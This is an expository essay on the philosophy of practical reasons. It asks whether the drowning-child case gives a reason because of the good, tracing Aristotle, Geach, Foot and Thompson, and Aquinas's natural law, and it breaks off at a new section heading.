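# Whether reasons for action get their authority from the good: Aristotelian, Thomist and contemporary accounts

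## What a normative reason is and what it would be to ground one

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. For example, the fact that the last train leaves in ten minutes is a reason to hurry. Philosophers disagree about what gives such facts their authority, since it is not obvious why a fact about a train bears on what anyone should do. One answer, rooted in Aristotle and dominant among medieval philosophers such as Thomas Aquinas, is that a fact is a reason for an action because it picks out something good about that action. Other philosophers treat reasons as basic, or trace them to how an ideal agent would deliberate, to the nature of agency, or to the agent's desires.

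The present debate is fairly young. David Hume and Immanuel Kant disagreed about the faculty of Reason and how far it can guide conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), attention had shifted over the previous sixty years from that faculty to reasons in the plural. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson drew philosophers of mind to the subject. In ethics, much of the interest came from a worry about whether everyone has good reason to do what morality requires.

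The discussion from here on uses one example. You are walking past a shallow pond and see a child drowning in it. You can wade in and pull the child out, but doing so will ruin your shoes. The case is adapted from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence and Morality* (1972), in which the rescuer only gets muddy clothes. Singer used it to argue that people in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief. The question here comes before his. Almost everyone agrees that the child's drowning is a reason to wade in, but what makes it a reason?

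### Reasons, verdicts and kinds of good

The fact that the child is drowning favours wading in, whether or not you do it. If you wade in because the child is drowning, that fact is also your motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which you act. But a motivating reason can differ from a normative one. Someone might rescue the child because a journalist is watching, in which case the hope of publicity motivates the rescue, while the drowning is still what favours it. Or a passer-by might mistake a floating doll for a child and plunge in. No child is in danger, so no such fact favours the plunge, though the passer-by's belief explains it and makes it reasonable. (Some philosophers say that the passer-by has a "subjective" reason. Here, "reason" on its own means the objective kind, a fact.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Othello, who kills Desdemona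 over an infidelity that never happened. The dispute about authority concerns normative reasons, and answering it with claims about motives causes much confusion.

The fact that wading in will ruin your shoes is also a reason, though a weak one, not to do it. Philosophers call a reason contributory when it has some weight but other reasons can outweigh it, and they distinguish such reasons from the overall verdict about what you ought to do. In a later telling of the story, Singer describes asking his students whether the shoes matter, or being late for work, and the students dismiss both. Their reaction fits two views. The shoes may count for something, but vastly less than the child's life. Or they may not count at all when a life is at stake, because the stronger consideration "silences" the weaker, as John McDowell puts it. On either view, protecting your shoes is still a good reason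 to walk round a puddle.

How contributory reasons add up to a verdict is a separate and hard problem. You may have most reason to attempt a dangerous rescue even though it isn't true that you ought to, since the rescue may go beyond duty. Maguire (2016), in *The Value-Based Theory of Reasons*, therefore distinguishes two levels of explanation, in which value explains reasons and their weights, and reasons explain what one ought to do. An account of why the drowning counts as a reason can leave open how much a person must give up for a stranger.

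Wading into cold water to save the child has little value for its own sake. Its value is instrumental, because it keeps the child alive. The child's life has final value, the value something has for its own sake and not as a means. (Many writers call this "intrinsic" value, but that word suggests that the value depends only on the thing's internal properties, which is a further and disputed claim.) Actions can have final value as well. Kiesewetter (2022), in *Are All Practical Reasons Based on Value?*, gives the example of going hiking with friends, which may be worth doing for the time spent together and not only for what comes of it. So someone who thinks that reasons come from the good need not think that only results matter.

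A further distinction is between what is good for someone and what is good without qualification. Pulling the child out of the pond is plainly good for the child, but whether it is also good without qualification is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) lists several doubters. Philippa Foot thought that when people seem to call something simply good, they mean that it is good for someone they leave unmentioned, and Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard hold that nothing can be good without being good for someone. If the rescue is good only for the child, a defender of the good still has to explain why it gives a reason to *you*, who gain nothing from it. Goodness without qualification seems better able to explain this, because it is not relative to any particular person. Christian Piller's *What is Goodness Good For?* (2014) describes, without endorsing,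 the view that what is good for a person gives that person self-interested reasons, while what is simply good gives reasons to anyone.

### What "because" means here

Suppose that the drowning is a reason because rescuing the child would be good. This "because" expresses what philosophers call grounding, a non-causal relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) gives the example of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. The picketing does not cause the strike, which has its causes in pay and benefits. Nor is striking the same thing as picketing, since drivers can also strike by obeying every safety regulation so carefully that work slows down. But on this occasion, picketing makes it the case that they are striking. The picketing is only a partial ground, because a full one would include other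 facts, such as that the picketers work for the company.

Grounding runs in one direction, so if the goodness of the rescue grounds the reason, the reason does not ground the goodness. Grounding also takes more than two things always occurring together. In *Varieties of Normative Explanation*, Väyrynen imagines that, necessarily, an act is right exactly when it maximises happiness, and also exactly when God commands it. It would still be a real question whether acts are right because God commands them or because they maximise happiness, and at most one of these explanations could be true. Socrates asks a question of this form in Plato's *Euthyphro*, namely whether the gods love a pious person for being pious or whether their love makes the person pious.

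Chang (2013), in *Grounding practical normativity*, separates grounding a reason from bringing it under a general principle. In the pond case, the principle might be that people should save lives when they can do so with little sacrifice. This may well be true, and in one sense the particular reason "comes from" it. But Chang asks which fact makes something a reason, and citing a principle does not answer that. She distinguishes several forms an answer might take. One fact may constitute another, as being H2O constitutes being water. A fact may have no further ground, in which case she calls it "self-grounded", though she allows that "ungrounded" would do as well. More controversially, one fact may create another without causing it, as when parents make it true that their baby's name is Winston by naming him that.

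This also separates the question of what your reason is from the question of what makes it a reason. Your reason to wade in is that the child will otherwise die. Value, desire or the will may explain why this fact is a reason. A defender of the good can therefore agree that the child's plight is the reason, and hold that the goodness of the rescue makes that plight a reason without being a second reason alongside it.

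Some facts are neither reasons nor the grounds of reasons, but still have to hold for something else to be a reason. Jonathan Dancy calls them enabling conditions. If a child is drowning, you might have no reason to wade in unless you can reach her, yet being able to reach her does not by itself count in favor of wading in. Enabling conditions complicate the whole debate, because a critic could grant that the drowning would be no reason unless rescue were good, and still hold that the goodness only enables the drowning to be a reason and does not ground it.

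Väyrynen cautions that the line between stating reasons and grounding them is not sharp. If reasons hold in virtue of desires, then someone at the edge of a pond with no relevant desire has no reason to wade in. That is a substantive claim about what the person has reason to do, and most people find it hard to believe. So a theory of the source of reasons can be tested against cases, like any other claim about how to act.

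### Four claims about reasons and the good

People who say that reasons depend on the good may have any of four things in mind:

- Co-occurrence: there is a reason to do something if and only if doing it has value.
- Explanation: whenever there is a reason to do something, there is one because doing it has value.
- Reduction: the concept of a reason breaks down into the concept of value, so that to think of the drowning as a reason is already to think something about what would be good.
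- The guise of the good: whatever people desire or intentionally do, they desire or do as good in some respect.

In Kiesewetter's formulation of the value-based theory, an agent has a reason to do something if, only if, and because doing it has value. The "because" makes this a claim about authority, since reasons and value could always occur together without the value explaining the reasons.

If every reason holds because of some value, there are no reasons for worthless acts. The explanatory claim therefore entails half of the claim that reasons and value always occur together. The other half, that there is a reason for every valuable act, may still be false. Going to a surprise party in your own honour may be well worth doing, but you cannot go because it is a surprise party for you without spoiling the surprise. Some philosophers conclude that the party gives you no reason to go. Kiesewetter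 has some sympathy with this point but thinks that defenders of the theory could meet it by adding conditions.

Conversely, even if reasons and value matched in every possible case, it would not follow that value grounds reasons. At the pond, the fact that the child will otherwise die might make wading in good and might, independently, make it something you have reason to do. The reason and the value would then always occur together, though neither grounded the other. The order could also run backwards, with reasons grounding value. Rowland (2016), in *Reasons as the Unity among the Varieties of Goodness*, argues that every sort of goodness can be analysed in terms of reasons for pro-attitudes (favourable attitudes such as desire or admiration). On this analysis, the rescue is good in that there are reasons to favour it.

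Rowland's analysis does not refute the explanation claim on its own because, as Kiesewetter points out, one could accept it and still say that reasons for *action* derive from value. An act that is good only because there was already a reason to do it would more clearly reverse the order of explanation. Kiesewetter thinks keeping a promise can be such an act, since it is good in that it discharges an obligation, and an obligation already involves a reason. If he is right about even one such case, value does not explain all reasons, even if the two always coincide. Cases in which they coincide therefore cannot establish the explanation claim, however many there are, though a single reason for a worthless act would refute it.

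Reducing reasons to value is more ambitious than explaining them by it. Stephen Finlay defends a version of the reduction in *Explaining Reasons*, analysing talk of normative reasons as talk of explanations of why acting would be good in some way. Kiesewetter observes that the value-based theory follows if such an analysis is correct, but that one can hold the theory without accepting the analysis. As Väyrynen notes, G. E. Moore denied that anyone could give an informative analysis of intrinsic goodness, yet held that things are intrinsically good in virtue of involving pleasure, knowledge or the appreciation of beauty. One might likewise think that the drowning is a reason in virtue of the good of rescue, but that the concept of a reason cannot be analysed.

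A bare identity explains nothing, because identity is symmetric, so an analysis of reasons in terms of goodness supports the explanation claim only if it shows what being a reason consists in. Much also depends on what "good" means in the analysis. For Finlay, goodness is always relative to some end, so a reader who hoped to trace reasons back to what is worth wanting may find that they trace back only to ends, whether or not those ends are worth pursuing.

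The guise of the good is a psychological thesis, at least in the first instance. Even if it is true without exception, so that the rescuer sees something good in saving the child and the person who hurries on sees something good in dry shoes, these are facts about motivating reasons. Someone who thinks that desires ground normative reasons could accept them all and add that the drowning is a reason for you because you want the child to live. Seeing an act as good also does not make it good, as Othello's case shows. Conversely, a counterexample to the guise of the good would not settle what makes facts into reasons. A man who smashes a washing machine in a rage, seeing nothing to be said for it, would be such a counterexample, but whether he has any reason to spare the machine would remain an open question.

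Answers to the pond question fall into five families. If reasons come from the good, the drowning is a reason to wade in because a child's life is worth saving and wading in would save it. If reasons have no further ground, the drowning simply counts in favour of wading in, and nothing more basic explains why. Philosophers who appeal to ideal deliberation hold that the drowning is a reason because a fully informed and rational version of you would want you to wade in, or because good reasoning would lead you from the fact that the child is drowning to wading in. If reasons come from agency itself, their authority comes from the will, or from standards that anyone who acts is committed to meeting. If reasons come from the agent's desires, the drowning is a reason for you because wading in would help bring about something you want. The families overlap in places. Bernard Williams, for example,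 combined desire and deliberation by tying a person's reasons to sound deliberation from the motivations that the person already has.

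## The Aristotelian account of good action

Aristotle asked what people aim at when they act, what is worth aiming at, and how thought and desire must fit together in a good choice. He never explicitly asked what makes a fact count in favour of an action. The view that reasons come from the good grew out of his answers, but those answers include both psychological and ethical claims.

### What every action aims at

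Aristotle begins *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I* with the common opinion that every art, inquiry, action and pursuit aims at some good. Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a ship and strategy at victory. Some ends serve others. Bridle-makers work for riders, and cavalry ride to win battles, so Aristotle ranks victory above a well-made bridle. An end can be a product, like the ship, or the activity itself.

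Aristotle reasons that if we want one thing for its own sake, and everything else for the sake of it, that thing must be the chief good. He adds that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would never stop and desire would be pointless. Critics have often called this argument fallacious, because every action could aim at some good without there being one good at which all actions aim. However, Aristotle's claim about the chief good is conditional, and he later allows that there may be several final ends.

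So far this is a claim about aims, and it applies equally to someone who walks past the pond to keep his shoes dry. To show that he has chosen badly, Aristotle needs to say what the chief good is. People agree to call it *eudaimonia*, which translators usually render as "happiness", although "living well" is closer because Aristotle means how a whole life goes, not a feeling. We choose honour, pleasure and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness, but nobody chooses happiness for the sake of those. People disagree about whether living well consists in pleasure, honour, wealth or something else.

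### The function argument

Aristotle tries to settle the disagreement by asking whether human beings have a function. The Greek word, *ergon*, also means "work" or "characteristic activity". His argument in chapter 7 runs as follows:

1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. The good of a flute-player, as a flute-player, lies in playing.
2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and tanners have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be strange if a human being as such had none.
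3. The human function must be peculiar to humans. This rules out nutrition and growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share.
4. What remains is an active life of the part of the soul that has reason, which covers both thinking and obeying what thought prescribes.
5. A thing and a good thing of the same kind have the same function. A lyre-player plays the lyre, and a good lyre-player plays it well.
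6. To perform a function well is to perform it with the excellence, or virtue, that belongs to it.
7. The human good is therefore "activity of soul in accordance with virtue", or with the best and most complete virtue if there are several. Aristotle adds that it takes a complete life, since one good day does not make anyone happy.

The second step is weak if the examples are supposed to prove it. Carpenters have a function because they have a trade, and eyes have one because they serve a body, but a human being as such has no trade and is not an organ of anything. Defenders reply that a function in Aristotle's sense is what a thing characteristically does as the kind of thing it is, whether or not anyone assigned it that purpose, and that every living thing has some way of living. The third step raises a different doubt, because humans are also the only animals that cook their food or charge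 interest on loans. The usual answer is that reason changes how humans do everything else, including how they eat and what they notice, rather than being one more distinctive activity.

The most important step for an account of reasons is from being a good human being to having a life that is good for the person who lives it. This step needs defending, because a good lyre-player may get nothing out of playing well, and Aristotle himself remarks that courage has ruined some men. The best reply is that nobody has a life apart from being human in which to do well, as a lyre-player has a life apart from playing the lyre. This is convincing about health but harder to accept about justice, because doing right can mean losing everything else.

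Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that anyone should wade into the pond. Aristotle calls his conclusion an outline. The claim that a good human being rescues drowning children has to come from an account of the particular virtues, and he thinks that only people with a decent upbringing can follow such an account, since they already accept the facts from which it starts. He can then say that the child's plight is a reason to wade in because responding to it is part of living well as a rational animal. This does not make the rescue a means to the rescuer's own happiness, because Aristotle thinks that happiness consists in acting well and that we would choose the virtues even if nothing resulted from them. The life he describes is also shared with parents, children, friends and fellow citizens, though he does not discuss rescuing strangers.

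### The real and the apparent good

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether people wish for the good or for whatever seems good to them, where "wish" is his term for the desire for an end. If the object of wish is the good, then something bad is not an object of wish, even for a man who plainly wants it. If it is whatever seems good, then nothing is by nature an object of wish, and opposite things will be objects of wish for different people.

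Aristotle accepts part of each view. He says that the object of wish is in truth the good, but for each person it is the apparent good. He compares this to food. What is really wholesome is wholesome for a healthy body, while other things suit a sick one. Both claims fit the Greek word for "object of wish", which, like the English "desirable", can mean either what someone wants or what deserves to be wanted. The apparent good explains what a person pursues, while the real good is what is worth pursuing. For the man who walks past the pond, dry shoes are the apparent good. They explain why he keeps walking, but that does not make them the thing most worth choosing.

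Aristotle also calls the good person a "norm and measure" in these matters. He says that the good person stands out by seeing the truth in each case, which suggests that the truth is there to see, and not that things are good because good people want them, as some readers might take him to mean. The good person would then measure goodness as a thermometer measures heat, without producing it. On this reading, Aristotle's answer to Socrates' question in the *Euthyphro* is that good people want the rescue because it is good.

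### What moves an animal

Aristotle sets out his theory of motivation in *De Anima*, his treatise on the soul. He considers two apparent sources of animal movement, thought and appetite. Appetite here covers every kind of desire, including wish. Thought never moves an animal alone. A doctor can know how to heal without healing anyone, and a weak-willed person can think that he should hold back and then go ahead. Appetite, by contrast, can move people against their own calculations.

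Aristotle concludes that appetite is the one faculty that moves an animal, and that appetite is itself moved by its object. That object is a good achievable in action, which causes movement without itself moving. It does so by being present to thought or imagination, so a merely apparent good can move the animal too. A dog that laps up sweet-tasting antifreeze moves in the same way as a dog that drinks water. Temptation is similar, because a pleasure close at hand looks good without qualification to someone who fails to look ahead.

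Aristotle, in *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, shows how such a movement comes about by laying it out like an argument. Commentators call the pattern a practical syllogism. One of his examples concerns a coat:

- I need something to cover me.
- A coat would cover me.
- So I need a coat.
- I ought to make what I need.
- So I make a coat.

The person then works backwards. To have a coat he may need cloth, and to have cloth he may need wool, so he begins by getting wool. Aristotle insists that the conclusion is itself an action, which follows at once if nothing prevents it. The premises are of two kinds, about what is good and about what is possible. At the pond, the premises might be that it would be good to save this child and that you can save her by wading in. The conclusion would be your wading in.

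The coat syllogism is not deductively valid, since a blanket would also cover the person. It makes more sense as a search for an adequate way to get what one needs. Aristotle says in the *Ethics* that when several means would work, we look for the easiest and best. But in *De Motu* he may not have been trying to give a logic at all. According to *Practical Syllogism in Context. De Motu 7 and Zoology*, the chapter belongs to a biological explanation of how animals feel, react and move, and the action follows with a necessity that is not logical. Another of Aristotle's examples supports this reading. Appetite supplies the wish to drink, perception identifies something as drink, and the animal drinks straight away. Still, the theory seems to bear on his account of human action and responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* notes.

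The word "ought" in the coat syllogism appears in a premise that the agent holds, and the agent may be wrong. If someone believes that he ought to poison his brother and that this powder is poison, the same pattern explains his action, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to do it.

### What makes a choice good

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle turns to what people ought to do. He says that a bad man who is clever can calculate correctly and get what he set out to get, but that what he gets is a great evil. Good deliberation has to reach something good. It also has to reach the right action by sound reasoning, since a person can arrive there through a false step. Someone who rescues a child because he mistakes her for the mayor's daughter and expects a reward has done what he ought, but he has not deliberated well.

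These remarks rest on the idea of practical truth. Aristotle compares pursuing and avoiding something with affirming and denying it. A desire can be right or wrong, just as a belief can be true or false. Choice combines the two because it is a desire that results from deliberation. A good choice has to meet three conditions: the reasoning is true, the desire is right, and the desire pursues just what the reasoning affirms. Aristotle calls this "truth in agreement with right desire". The poisoner may reason truly from a wrong desire. A would-be rescuer may rightly want to save a drowning child but throw her a rope that is too short. A third person may see that he should wade in but keep walking, because his desire does not follow his reasoning.

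Aristotle's account would be circular if practical reasoning were true because it agrees with right desire, and desire were right because it agrees with true reasoning. He can avoid this because he holds that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Reasoning about means is true if the means would work, and the desire is right if the end really is good. This requires that some ends really are good and that someone can recognise them. Aristotle thinks we recognise them through practical wisdom, which he defines as a reasoned and true capacity to act with regard to what is good or bad for human beings. He also thinks that vice destroys this capacity, so that a person ruined by pleasure no longer sees what he ought to choose or why. Thomas Aquinas later built his own account of practical reason on these texts.

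### Geach on "good"

Modern Aristotelians wanted to say what makes an end or an action really good without appealing to a mysterious property of goodness. Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), thought that such a property only seems necessary because philosophers misunderstand the adjective "good". "Red" keeps its meaning from noun to noun. If you see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together you know that it is a red car. But you could not learn that it is a good car by combining the information that it is good with the information that it is a car. "Good" behaves more like "big". A big flea is not a big animal, since what counts as big depends on the noun. Geach called adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "good" attributive, and concluded that nothing is simply good or bad: "there is only being a good or bad so-and-so".

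This does not make "good" ambiguous. Geach compares it to "the square of", which has one meaning even though there is no single number you can multiply every number by to get its square. Someone who knows what a knife is for can work out what a good knife is like, whatever his own tastes, just as someone who knows a number can work out its square. Aristotle had made a related point against Plato's single Form of the Good when he argued that honour, wisdom and pleasure are not good in the same way.

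If Geach is right, goodness without qualification cannot explain why the drowning is a reason for you. He thought that an act can be good, and a fate can be good for someone, but that it makes no sense to ask whether an event is simply good or bad. Many people find this too strong. A person can grant that something is an excellent thumbscrew and still think it bad that there are thumbscrews, and here "bad" does not mean "bad of its kind". But an Aristotelian can give up the claim that "good" is always attributive. The account needs only the claim that "good human action" works like "good knife", so that what makes a human action good depends on what human action is.

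Geach admits that the step from "human action" to "good human action" is much harder than the step from "knife" to "good knife", and he does not work it out. He also sees that even if adultery is a bad human action, that description may not deter someone who is about to commit it. If that person asks why it should, Geach thinks the only relevant answer appeals to something the person wants. People who do not want a knife can ignore which knives are good, but nobody can avoid choosing how to act, and he cites Aristotle's remark that acting well is an end without qualification. Calling a way of acting bad is therefore relevant to everyone's choices.

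The adulterer cannot avoid acting, but it does not follow that he wants to act well as a human being. He may only want to act in a way that gets him what he is after. And if the badness of adultery counts against it only because everyone wants to act well, then the authority of the good seems to depend on desire after all.

### Natural goodness

Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot took up the step that Geach left open. Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, begins by imagining that you find an odd jellyfish on a reef and suspect that it is a deformed member of a species you know. Then you find many more like it, realise that this is a new species and start to write a monograph. Its sentences have the same form as "the wolf hunts in packs". They describe how a kind of creature lives, and Thompson calls them natural-historical judgements.

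For Thompson, the judgements in a monograph on a jellyfish describe a life form. They belong to a system that shows what each part and phase does in the creature's life, and they are not statistics. The monograph may describe how the egg develops into a polyp and the polyp into an adult, although nearly all the eggs perish. If even a sizeable share survived, the sea would soon fill up with jellyfish. The monograph may also say that the adult has 144 tentacles, although the average specimen has fewer because some have broken off.

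Judgements of defect follow from these. Once you know that the adult has 144 tentacles, you can say that a particular animal is missing one. The original specimen was sound as a member of its own species, though it would have been badly deformed as a member of the familiar one. The standard depends on the life form, so slow movement is a defect in a hare but not in a tortoise.

Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), extends this pattern to the will. An oak needs deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves live by hunting together, so a wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt is also defective, however well it does for itself. Human beings depend on one another too. They need to rely on promises, teach their children and get help when they are in danger, which they do by giving weight to certain considerations when deciding how to act. Someone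 who gives no weight to a promise, or to a stranger's drowning, therefore has a defect of will in the same sense that the oak and the wolf are defective. Foot thinks human good includes more than survival and reproduction, so a person who chooses to have no children because of other work is not defective, although a plant that sets no seed would be.

For Thompson, to call an act unjust is to criticise the working of the agent's practical reason, much as one might criticise a person's eyesight. On this view, the reasons we have are those we take account of when we reason well. The drowning is a reason for you because a human being who reasons well gives weight to it. Reasons still depend on the good, but on the goodness of a way of reasoning and willing, not necessarily on the value of the rescue or its results.

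### Whether biology supports such norms

Eckert (2025), following Kristján Kristjánsson, notes that the neo-Aristotelian project depends on its conception of human nature. Eckert thinks that Foot and Thompson supply the right conception and that critics often misunderstand them. Lewens (2020), in *Species natures*, raises two problems for this conception. The first is underdetermination, since it is unclear what makes one description of a life form true and a competing one false. The second comes from psychological work on "folk essentialism", the tendency to credit each species with a hidden inner nature. If people think this way whether or not species have such natures, their confidence in sentences like "the wolf hunts in packs" is poor evidence that the life forms these sentences are meant to describe exist.

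Bluegill sunfish illustrate the first problem. Some males build nests and guard the eggs, while others stay small, slip into those nests and fertilise eggs without guarding them. Counting males will not settle whether the small males are defective guardians or male bluegills have two ways of life, because natural-historical judgements are not statistical. Reproductive success will not settle it either, since both kinds of male leave offspring.

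Foot replies that she is asking what part a feature plays in the creature's life now, whereas to call it an adaptation is to describe how it spread in the past. She therefore need not approve of everything natural selection has favoured, such as a male lion's killing of another male's cubs, but her reply does not settle which description of the bluegill is right. Thompson's defenders can add that the judgements support one another, so the better description is the one that makes more sense of the rest of the animal's life. Part of how the bluegill lives may simply be that some males guard and others sneak.

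Thompson also replies, more ambitiously, that biologists cannot avoid life forms because they need them to describe organisms at all. Cell division looks much the same under a microscope in an amoeba and in a human being, but in the amoeba it is reproduction, while in the human being it is usually part of growth or repair. Looking more closely at the cell will not reveal the difference. You have to know what kind of creature it is and how that kind lives. Lewens agrees that we presuppose life forms when we describe organisms, but suggests that we may be projecting them on to nature. His point is fair, since the fact that we need a concept does not show that anything corresponds to it. But it applies to wings and stomachs as much as to the will, so it gives no special reason to doubt natural goodness in human beings.

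Underdetermination is more serious in the human case. Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias*, held that justice is a convention that restrains the naturally strong. As Thompson grants, Callicles could accept everything about life forms and defects and still disagree about which humans are defective. Field observation will not settle that dispute. Foot can answer him only with an ethical argument, that people live badly without justice.

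### The wolf that acquires reason

Suppose Foot has described the life of wolves correctly. John McDowell, in *Two Sorts of Naturalism*, imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It still feels the urge to join the hunt, but it can now step back from the urge and consider alternatives, such as idling while the others hunt and then taking its share of the meat. It asks why it should help with the hunt. Telling it that wolves need to hunt together does not answer its question, because it can eat well as long as the others keep hunting. Nor can it infer anything about itself from what wolves need. As McDowell points out, even if human beings have 32 teeth, I cannot conclude that I have 32. David Copp and David Sobel similarly ask Foot why anyone should especially care about being a good human being.

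Foot answers that the wolf is asking for too much. In wanting a reason, it must already be relying on some standard of what counts as one. If that standard is self-interest, Foot asks why self-interest should be privileged. She thinks there is no neutral idea of practical rationality, prior to any idea of goodness, by which we could judge whether to be just. On her view, part of reasoning well as a human being is recognising that a promise or a cry for help gives us reason to act. No further reason can be given to someone who sees this and still asks why they should reason well.

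Foot can also reply that a wolf able to reason is not the kind of animal that "Wolves hunt in packs" describes. That sentence is about animals that cannot ask why they should hunt in packs. A wolf that could ask would live differently, and facts about ordinary wolves do not show what good reasoning would be for it. Human beings have always been able to ask such questions, so Foot's standards for them are standards of reasoning from the start.

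Thompson adds that we know some things about our own life form without observing it, because we are members of it and exercise its powers. His critics, he says, picture facts about human nature as reaching us from outside, like a zoologist's findings about wolves. But when you see that a child is drowning and take that as a reason to wade in, you already show some grasp of how a human being reasons well. You do not infer that you should wade in from a discovery that humans need rescuers. That need is not part of your reason, though it may help explain why the drowning is a reason.

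McDowell would accept much of this. He thinks that upbringing gives people a "second nature" which lets them recognise reasons, and that ethics neither needs nor can have a foundation in facts that someone without that upbringing could appreciate. But if the replies work, they do so by giving up such a foundation. Studying human life will not settle a person's doubt about whether the drowning matters unless the study already uses ethical judgements about which human lives go well. We can use natural goodness to explain what sort of fact makes the drowning a reason, but not to prove to someone like Callicles that it is one.

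Tying reasons to a life form has a further unwelcome consequence, which Thompson accepts. If good practical reasoning is good human reasoning, we cannot say what would count as a reason for intelligent Martians, and he thinks that Callicles might be exactly right about them. A Martian at the edge of the pond could fully understand that the child will die and, without any defect, have no reason to wade in. Anyone who thinks that the value of the child's life gives a passer-by a reason to save her will find this hard to believe, because that value does not depend on whether the passer-by is human.

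## Aquinas and the natural law account of practical reason

Aristotle argued that the human good lies in the activity of a rational soul, but he gave no general account of what it is for something to be good. Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), a Dominican friar who taught in Paris and Italy, tried to supply one. His *Summa Theologiae* explains what makes anything good, how the good moves the will, and how practical reason arrives at precepts about what to do.

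### Goodness and being

In *Of Goodness In General*, an early question of the *Summa*, Aquinas argues that goodness and being are the same in reality and differ only in idea. His argument has five steps:

1. To be good is to be in some way desirable.
2. A thing is desirable only in so far as it is perfect, since all things desire their own perfection.
3. A thing is perfect in so far as it is actual.
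4. Existence is what makes anything actual.
5. So a thing is good in so far as it exists.

"Perfect" here means complete, and "actual" contrasts with "merely potential", as an oak contrasts with an acorn. Calling something good means calling it a being and adding only that it is desirable. The two words describe the same thing differently, just as the same slope is uphill or downhill depending on which way a person is walking. Philosophers call goodness and being "convertible", meaning that whatever has one has the other.

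For Aquinas, a thing exists outright as soon as it exists at all, but it is good outright only when it has all the completeness it ought to have. A blind eye has some goodness because it has some being, but it is a bad eye because it cannot see. Badness is therefore the lack of something that belongs to a thing of that kind. Porter (2025), in *Normativity and the Good*, connects this with Geach's view that "good" always depends on the noun it goes with. Aquinas also needs no mysterious extra property to explain what is bad about the drowning, because the child is losing the life that belongs to her as a living being.

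The second step of the argument raises two problems. The first is that "desirable" is ambiguous in the same way as Aristotle's "object of wish". If Aquinas meant only what people in fact desire, anything that anyone wanted would be good. But he says that things are desirable because they are perfect, so their perfection explains the desire and not the other way round. The second problem is harder, because he speaks of each thing's desire for its *own* perfection. That explains why the child's life is desirable to her, but not yet why it should matter to a passing stranger.

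Aquinas also divides the good into three, by comparing desire to a body that moves through some places, reaches another and rests there. People want the useful, such as bitter medicine, only as a means to something else. He calls what they want for its own sake the *bonum honestum*, which translators render as the "virtuous", "noble" or "fitting" good. The pleasant is desire's rest in what it has attained. At the pond, wading is useful, saving the child is fitting, and your relief when she breathes is pleasant. These are ways in which a thing can be good, so one act can be good in several of them. Aquinas applies the word "good" chiefly to the fitting, then to the pleasant and last to the useful.

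### How the good moves the will

Aquinas holds that everything has an inclination that follows from what it is, as fire has an inclination to heat. In *The Objects of the Will*, he calls the will a rational appetite, an inclination towards what the intellect presents as good. While a plant tends towards a good that exists in reality, a person tends towards what he apprehends as good, which, as Aristotle had said, may only appear so. Aquinas grants that people also have attitudes to what they see as bad, but thinks these consist in avoiding it.

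The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason* explains that, for Aquinas, intellect and will alternate in bringing about an action. Suppose a child needs rescuing from the water. You see that saving the child would be good, and you wish to do it. You form the intention, consider how to do it, judge that wading in is quicker than fetching a rope, choose to wade, and move your legs. The full sequence has up to twelve steps, though Aquinas did not think that people consciously go through them all. He says that in willing the means you will the end, so in wanting to wade you want the child to be safe.

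You remain free at the point of choice because no particular good is perfect. Your intellect can attend to what is good about the rescue or to what it lacks. A passer-by who keeps thinking about the cold water may judge against going in, and his will then follows that judgement.

This explains what people pursue, but what they ought to pursue is a matter for practical reason and its principles.

### The first principle and the three inclinations

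The most famous passage on those principles is the second article of question 94, *The Natural Law*. Aquinas thinks of natural law as the way rational creatures share in God's ordering of the world. He asks whether it contains one precept or many, and answers that it contains many, all with a single root.

Aquinas begins by comparing the precepts of natural law with the first principles of proof. Both are self-evident, but a proposition can be self-evident in itself without being self-evident to everyone. "A human being is rational" is self-evident in itself because rationality is part of what a human being is, but someone who doesn't know what a human being is won't find it so. Other truths, such as that a whole is greater than its part, are self-evident to everyone because everyone understands the terms.

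According to Aquinas, the first thing anyone grasps is being, and the principle that one cannot affirm and deny the same thing at the same time rests on it. Practical reason, which is reason directed towards action, first grasps the good, because every agent acts for an end, and an end has the character of a good. Aquinas draws the first precept of natural law, that good is to be done and pursued and evil avoided, from the idea that the good is what all things desire.

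The first precept does not say what is good. Aquinas fills it in by adding that reason naturally grasps as good whatever human beings have a natural inclination towards. He sorts these inclinations into three levels:

- With all substances, human beings share an inclination to preserve their own being. Whatever sustains human life and wards off threats to it therefore belongs to natural law.
- With other animals, they share inclinations to the union of male and female, the raising of offspring and similar things.
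- As rational beings, they have inclinations of their own, such as to know the truth about God and to live in society. Precepts to avoid ignorance and not to offend the people one lives with belong here.

Aquinas considers the objection that, if natural law rested on the many parts of human nature, it would have to include the inclinations of the lower parts. He replies that these inclinations belong to natural law in so far as reason regulates them, so an urge does not become a reason just by being natural. In the next article he adds that human beings have a natural inclination to act according to reason, which he equates with acting virtuously.

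The child's life seems to fall under the first level, since wading in would ward off a threat to human life. But the inclination Aquinas describes there is each thing's tendency to preserve *itself*. To get from that to a precept about the child, reason has to grasp that her life is the same kind of good as your own, or rely on the third level's inclination to live with others. Aquinas does not spell out this step in the article.

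Aquinas also recognises that general precepts may not hold in every case. For example, people ought to return what others have entrusted to them, but not to someone who wants it back in order to attack their country. The more detail one adds to a precept, the more ways it can fail. The precepts therefore leave a good deal to judgement about the particular case.

### Do the basic goods rest on human nature?

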